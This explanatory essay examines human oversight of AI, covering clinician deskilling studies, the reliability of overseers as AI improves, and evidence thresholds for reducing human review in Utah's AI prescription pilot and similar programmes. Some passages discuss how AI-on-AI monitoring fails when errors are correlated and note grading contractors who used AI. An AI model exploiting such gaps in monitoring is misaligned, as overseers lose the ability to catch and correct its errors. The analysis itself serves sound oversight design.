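Simple statistics suggest that both reactions can be too strong. If a system has been right 50 times in a row, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%. (When there have been no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit.) If it makes one error in its first 100 cases, the plausible range runs from almost zero to about 5%. One error is therefore weak evidence of how often the system fails, though it may reveal a kind of failure the reviewer had not expected.

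*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics experts came to trust an AI planning tool even though they knew its faults. The paper also points out that such studies examine whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still do the work without it.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

Deskilling is the loss of a person's own ability after AI has been doing the task. The best-known evidence of it comes from four Polish clinics that introduced software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. As part of a trial, the clinics switched the software on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done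 without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the AI software, they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

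The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found fewer growths simply because they were tired or hurried. He also doubted that doctors averaging over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

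Some of the study's other results are also reasons for caution. Detection fell most in the clinics that had started with the highest rates, which could happen if those clinics had just had an unusually good few months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same. The researchers told The Hospitalist that a drop across several centres and most of the doctors pointed to a real change in behaviour. That may be right, but doctors who search less carefully because they are used to having help haven't necessarily lost the skill.

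On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a higher rate than on days without it but no higher than before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI did make the doctors worse at working without it, randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefits. Those trials compare examinations with and without AI at the same time, so the doctors working without it may already be performing below their old standard.

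### A different result in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors' previous experience | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
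|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as before they had it. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage.

The two studies may be consistent. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after the AI is removed. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a hospital that plans to keep its software, since its doctors would have no chance to recover. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, its results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

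In a review of AI and diagnosis, Sánchez classed deskilling as a "signal", meaning a finding that needs better evidence. Sánchez found the Polish study but not the Norwegian one, whose results are a good reason to keep that classification.

### Skills that never form

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already has, from two other problems. In never-skilling, AI does the work that would have taught a trainee the skill. In mis-skilling, people learn the AI's mistakes. Never-skilling may matter more in the long run, because today's trainees will be the reviewers once current experts retire.

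*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 software developers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. The half who could use an assistant based on GPT-4o didn't finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a later quiz without AI, compared with 67% for the others. Reviewing AI-written code requires finding and explaining errors, and the gap was largest on questions about that skill, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

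How developers used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Those who asked it for explanations, or made sure they understood the code it wrote, averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, depending on their approach. Those who mostly left the writing or debugging to the assistant averaged between 24% and 39%. The developers chose their own approach, so those who asked more questions may already have been keener to learn.

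Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern in much shorter sessions. In one of their experiments, 585 people practised fractions, some with help from GPT-5, and then solved three more problems alone. People who had used AI solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% for the others. Among the AI users, those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and participants weren't paid more for correct answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about lasting harm.

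Good work done with AI can also hide a lack of skill. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse after losing access to it, and that their results with AI overstated what they could do alone. An employer who promotes a trainee to reviewer because of her AI-assisted work may likewise be overestimating what she can do without it.

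Other experiments have found no harm or even a benefit. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI on a business problem did no worse on follow-up questions without it, and those with less education did slightly better. Midwest Frontier AI describes a trial by four University of Minnesota law professors with about 100 law students, some of whom used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start of a project. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, the benefits lasted after the students lost access to the AI, although the professors had expected early use to weaken the students' later reasoning.

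The most useful evidence about professionals comes from a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. According to The Signal, a newsletter, lawyers who had used AI outperformed the others by 0.32 standard deviations on a final task done without AI. Most of this advantage came from senior lawyers. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did very well or very badly, as Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. The trial's researchers think AI helped some juniors learn faster but took the place of learning for others. Google had a commercial interest in the trial, whose registered design, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, mentions the company's goals for acquiring users.

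Yao's own research covers a longer period, following 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Yao inferred AI use from their practice records, such as how often they solved a problem at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, programmers whose records looked more AI-assisted improved slightly more slowly, with a difference of about 6% of the average gain. Among those who had reached contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. This fits the idea that serious learners use AI to practise rather than to avoid practising, but Yao could not observe AI use directly.

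Teachers and employers can influence which of these happens. Yao cites a 2025 experiment in secondary-school mathematics in which an ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades by 17% on exams taken without AI. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without the loss on exams. AI designed for teaching can teach well. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, a meta-analysis of 12 trials in medical education, found AI-assisted training better than traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures, and about as good for assessment and diagnosis.

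*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals should perhaps restrict AI until trainees have learned the basics. This could protect future patients but leave present ones worse off. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps in about 8 more patients per hundred when they had AI, so they might miss more polyps without it. Closer supervision by senior doctors could make up for some of that, but it would cost money.

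### Does better AI weaken its overseers?

In July 2026, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argued, much as Bainbridge had in 1983, that better automation can make people worse at overseeing it. A more capable system takes over more of the work, so its overseers get less practice. They also check it less because it is usually right. Mitchell and colleagues made a similar argument about people who supervise AI agents, and experienced users do approve more agent actions automatically.

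Yao cites some direct evidence for this, a 2022 study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. But part of the Forum's evidence shows AI overtaking experts rather than experts getting worse. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts score about 65%, while the best AI score rose from 39% in 2023 to roughly 94% in 2026. Regular practice might keep experts at 65%, but they would still struggle to correct a system that scores 94%.

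Weaker oversight does not necessarily make results worse. Suppose an old system errs in 10% of cases and the reviewer corrects 60% of those errors, leaving errors in 4% of cases. (This ignores right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.) A new system errs in 2% of cases, and the reviewer, now out of practice, corrects only 20% of those errors, leaving errors in 1.6% of cases. Even if she corrected none, the error rate would be 2%, still lower than before. But if the new system erred in 6% of cases, she would have to correct at least a third of its errors to keep the final error rate from rising above 4%.

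This calculation assumes that each error does as much harm as before. Errors may do more harm if an organisation gives a trusted system more serious cases. In the example, the new arrangement would do more total harm than the old one if each remaining error were more than two and a half times as harmful.

The argument also depends on whether anything else would catch the errors. A programmer's tests may catch a fault that a reviewer misses, but nobody may ever discover that a recruiter wrongly rejected someone. Overseers' own skills matter most when the AI suddenly stops working. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives the example of a cyberattack that leaves doctors without their usual AI support. In a call centre that Yao mentions, workers who lost their AI assistant during outages still handled chats faster than they had before they started using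 it. That is reassuring about routine work, but chat speed is a poor guide to how well a doctor would cope in an emergency.

Like Bainbridge, the Forum's article recommends regular practice without the automation. The Polish study raises doubt about this. After the software arrived, the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, and their detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, practice alone was not enough to prevent it. Doctors might also need to learn what they had missed.

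Sánchez proposes that hospitals evaluate audits of how well clinicians work without AI. A hospital would need roughly 800 examinations from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, so it could realistically audit a department but not an individual doctor.

### How far should a system rely on a person's correction?

An AI system can also give a person's judgement too much or too little weight. Yao cites a 2022 study in which AI passed work to people efficiently because it could assess its own knowledge accurately. People were worse at deciding what to pass to the AI because they misjudged their own knowledge.

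A person's corrections also become less reliable as the system improves, even if her own ability stays the same. With *e*, *c* and *f* as in earlier sections, the share of her overrides that are correct is

*ec* / (*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

If a reviewer overrides 40% of a system's wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, 69% of her overrides are correct when the system errs in 10% of cases, but only 29% are correct when it errs in 2%. A developer who retrained the more accurate system on all her overrides would mostly be training it on mistakes.

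A reviewer's mistakes don't justify letting the system ignore her. An unnecessary order to stop may cause only a short delay, and a system that could dismiss her wrong corrections could also dismiss her correct ones. An organisation can let her override stand in that case and have someone else check it before the developer uses it for training.

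## When could human review be reduced or withdrawn?

Some AI systems already act without anyone approving each result. Robotaxis are the best-known example, but medicine is a better guide to what a regulator might require before letting an organisation remove human review.

### Eye scans and X-rays

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to give a medical screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. A clinic assistant photographs the eyes of someone with diabetes, and the software checks the images for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to return for another scan in a year.

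The maker had tested the software on 900 people at ten primary care sites and compared its results with those of specialists who graded more detailed images separately. Among the 819 people with usable results, the software detected 173 of 198 cases and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 people who did not need a referral. Both rates exceeded minimums the researchers had set in advance. The software missed one case in eight, but the disease usually takes years to progress, so the next scan may catch a missed case in time.

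The FDA kept the permitted use narrow, excluding pregnant women, people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, and anyone already diagnosed with retinopathy. The maker must report serious malfunctions, and major changes to the software need new clearance. The company accepts liability for the software's errors and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has recommended both for makers of autonomous systems since 2019.

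Without AI eye examinations, many patients would not be examined. In a 2024 randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered an AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist.

The AI software ChestLink, which received European certification in 2022, issues a report by itself only when it rates a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence. Radiologists read the rest. In a 2023 Danish study of 1,529 patients, it flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, so radiologists would have had about 8% fewer X-rays to read. In 2025, the British skin-cancer software DERM gained European certification to clear patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist's review.

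### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The patient proves her identity and photographs her medicine bottle. The software compares the prescription with a pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent blood tests. It then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

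The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set out three phases.

| Phase | What doctors review | Original length |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| Two | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it | Next 1,000 patients |
| Three | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Ongoing |

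The state later tightened these terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can enter phase two, and the office must approve the move. The office also removed two drugs from the list of about 190. One of them was flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

In August 2026, doctors were still approving every renewal. The pilot's first term ran until October, and the office had to decide whether to extend it.

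In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, about the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. So in about 2 of every 100 requests (3% of 72%), the AI recommended a renewal that neither doctor accepted on the information it had gathered. In about 9 of every 100 requests, it referred a patient whom the doctor thought it could have handled.

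The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, notes that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. But these doctors worked for Doctronic, and an independent evaluation had only begun. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, and there was no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

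Liability is only partly settled. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, patients keep their right to sue, and the company must have malpractice insurance or cover claims itself. But the state has agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if she had no direct contact with the patient. She is therefore less likely to be blamed for a system she doesn't control, but her name on the prescription is also less of a safeguard. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts had not worked out who is liable, mostly because few people had brought such claims.

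Utah has since gone further, approving a pilot in October in which Nolla Health's AI writes initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can prescribe only certain creams and gels, and only to adults who are not pregnant and don't have severe acne. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription. The company can move to reviewing prescriptions after they are issued only if the AI has at least 95% agreement with doctors over hundreds of cases and has never missed a case where the rules required it to stop. After a severe adverse event, doctors go back to reviewing everything.

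### What financial regulators said

In February, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that firms had told the Bank of England that human-in-the-loop review was breaking down as they used more AI. In May, executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that overall accountability mattered more than such review. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that regulators warned that human oversight of individual outputs was an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before they used AI.

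Banks already run many systems this way. Employees don't approve each card payment, but an executive answers for the payment system if it fails. That executive can also change the software, the staffing or the limits on what the system may do, which a reviewer with a queue of cases usually can't.

This kind of accountability works best when failures are costly to the bank or visible to its regulator. A wrongly refused loan is often neither, because the bank loses only a little interest and the applicant may never learn of the mistake. The remarks also did not change the law, so a European bank that removes its loan reviewers must still comply with the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions.

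### What should replace case-by-case review?

Some doctors' organisations want a person to keep reviewing every consequential decision, at least for now. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, arguing that each refill requires a doctor to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) opposed autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they were safe. It argued that agreement between the AI and doctors does not show whether the AI misses important problems. A refill request may also be a rare chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

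Doctors don't always reassess the patient, which is a problem for this position. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic said clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact. Doctronic has an interest in saying so, but the American College of Physicians also worries that doctors will trust AI recommendations too much. If a doctor approves a renewal in ten seconds, the patient has waited for approval without being reassessed.

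Others would have people stop reviewing every case and instead handle sampling, audits and appeals. The financial regulators' remarks and Utah's third phase point this way. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes matching oversight to risk, with a person in the loop for medium and high risks and on the loop for low ones. It quotes Green's call for a shift from human to institutional oversight, though Green proposed the shift to make agencies justify their tools, not to save money on reviewers.

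The main argument for reviewing only a sample of cases is that it uses reviewers' time better. A reviewer with 1,000 minutes can spend one minute on each of 1,000 cases or 20 minutes on each of 50. The second choice gives her time to find out whether a decision was right and to look for patterns across cases. But the other 950 people get no review, and if Cigna's expectations are a guide, few would appeal a wrong decision.

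AI systems could instead check one another, with people handling the disagreements. Anthropic already does something similar for Claude Code, and Doctronic's agreement provides for a language model to judge every patient interaction. Software can check every case without getting tired, and Claude Code's automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

Using a second AI to check the first is much less effective if both make the same mistakes. Suppose one AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases. If a second AI catches 90% of them, 20 get through. If it cannot detect half of the errors and catches 90% of the other half, 110 get through. People who review only disagreements would never see those cases, because the two systems agree on them. In Shi and colleagues' data, two AI models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's, so replacing a person with a second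 model may make this problem worse.

An organisation may also end up with AI checking AI without choosing to. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors hired to grade OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

Finally, some people want humans to keep making certain decisions however accurate AI becomes. Human Rights Watch takes this view of lethal force, and Corrêa and colleagues see human involvement more generally as a political choice. The best argument is that people are owed a hearing. A parent who may lose custody of her child should be able to put her case to someone she could persuade, and a more accurate prediction doesn't give her that chance.

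This principle may harm other people, however. If judges wrongly removed 50 children from their families in every 1,000 cases and software would wrongly remove 20, leaving the decision to judges would mean 30 more wrongful removals per 1,000 cases. Supporters therefore need to say how much accuracy they would give up, and for which decisions.

Better evidence could settle much of the disagreement among the first three positions. The American College of Physicians, for example, leaves open autonomous renewals after independent evaluation. The fourth position does not depend on accuracy, so a government has to decide which decisions that position covers before setting any performance test.

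### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an AI system fails at a rate *p*, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. If the system then handled 100,000 cases a year, about 100 of them could fail. An organisation would need about 300,000 cases without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000.

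Utah's 250 prescriptions per group are a small sample by this standard. Even if the AI made no serious mistakes in them, its true rate could be as high as 1.2%. Another 1,000 prescriptions without a serious mistake would lower that upper limit to 0.24%.

A clean record is also weaker evidence if reviewers miss failures. If they notice only 40% of them, seeing none in 3,000 cases means the true failure rate could be about 1 in 400, rather than the 1 in 1,000 it could be if they noticed every failure.

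An average failure rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. If 1% of the 3,000 patients were pregnant, the record includes only 30 of them. Even with no failures among those 30, their true failure rate could be almost 10%.

The calculation is also reliable only if future cases resemble past ones and the system stays the same. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company gets one use of AI approved and then expands or changes it with less scrutiny. Doctronic's founders hope to add new prescriptions, such as for antibiotics, in low-risk situations, according to Fortune (2026). One long-term model Utah is considering would license AI somewhat like a doctor, with a monitored "digital residency". A resident's good record is some evidence of how she will work next year, but software may behave differently after an update, which makes its earlier record weaker evidence.

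Failures may not be independent either. A doctor who misremembers a drug interaction endangers her own patients, but an update that introduces the same error into an AI system could endanger everyone who renews that drug through the system until somebody notices. A regulator can limit this damage by restricting how many cases an updated system handles in its first weeks.

### A test for relaxing review

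An organisation that wants to relax review should be able to answer five questions:

1. How often is the AI wrong on the organisation's own cases?
2. How severe are the errors, and can anyone reverse them?
3. Are the remaining checks independent of the AI?
4. Can people appeal, and does the appeal work?
5. What result would bring full review back?

The second answer determines how good the others must be. Similarly, Utah's AI office is less willing to test a system when a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo.

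Lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug on Doctronic's list, shows how the test might work. It can raise blood potassium to dangerous levels and seriously harm a foetus, so doctors order occasional blood tests and avoid prescribing it in pregnancy. The state has to decide whether the AI may renew a prescription for it before a doctor has reviewed the case.

The published results don't give an error rate for lisinopril. They combine many drugs, and they measure agreement with Doctronic's own doctors, who were reviewing a decision the AI had already made. A group of 250 prescriptions might include only a few dozen for lisinopril. The state could ask independent doctors to judge 1,500 lisinopril requests without seeing the AI's recommendations. If the AI made no serious mistakes on these requests, its true rate of serious mistakes would probably be below 0.2%.

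Most wrong renewals would do little harm in the first day or two. If the doctor reviews the renewal within that time, she can phone the patient and cancel the prescription, so phase two is a fairly small step. Pregnancy is an exception, since harm to a foetus may be permanent, and the AI should refer any patient who may be pregnant to a doctor before renewing. Phase three would be a much bigger change, because a patient could take the drug for 90 days without any doctor noticing the mistake. Limiting renewals to 30 days would reduce that risk.

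The remaining checks are only partly independent. A pharmacist can see what other medicines the patient collects but often can't see her blood tests. The language model that judges the conversation has the same information as the AI that conducted it. If the patient wrongly says her last test was normal, she could mislead both. Checking the laboratory's record would catch the error, and the state has listed better links to medical records among its improvements to the pilot.

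Patients can ask for a doctor at any point and can complain to the state, which should help those the AI wrongly refuses. But a patient whose renewal the AI wrongly approves has no reason to appeal, because she got what she asked for. Only a doctor's review or a check of sampled cases is likely to find that mistake before it makes her ill.

Utah can change or cancel the pilot at any time, but a numerical trigger set in advance would make it harder to explain away bad results. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 lisinopril prescriptions a month in phase three, and doctors check a random 100. The state could restore full review if they found three or more wrong renewals in a month. If the true error rate were 0.5%, this would happen by chance in about 1.4% of months. If the rate rose to 3%, there would be a 58% chance of restoring full review after the first month and an 82% chance by the end of the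 second. Until then, about 27 wrong renewals a month would go unchecked, so a single serious injury should also restore full review, as in the acne pilot. Doctronic would need enough doctors ready to take over, since reviewing 1,000 renewals at three minutes each takes 50 hours.

On this test, Utah could reasonably move lisinopril to phase two for patients who have a recent normal blood test on record and could not be pregnant, once independent doctors have confirmed the AI's accuracy. Doctors should keep approving the other renewals in advance. The state does not yet have the evidence to move anyone to phase three.
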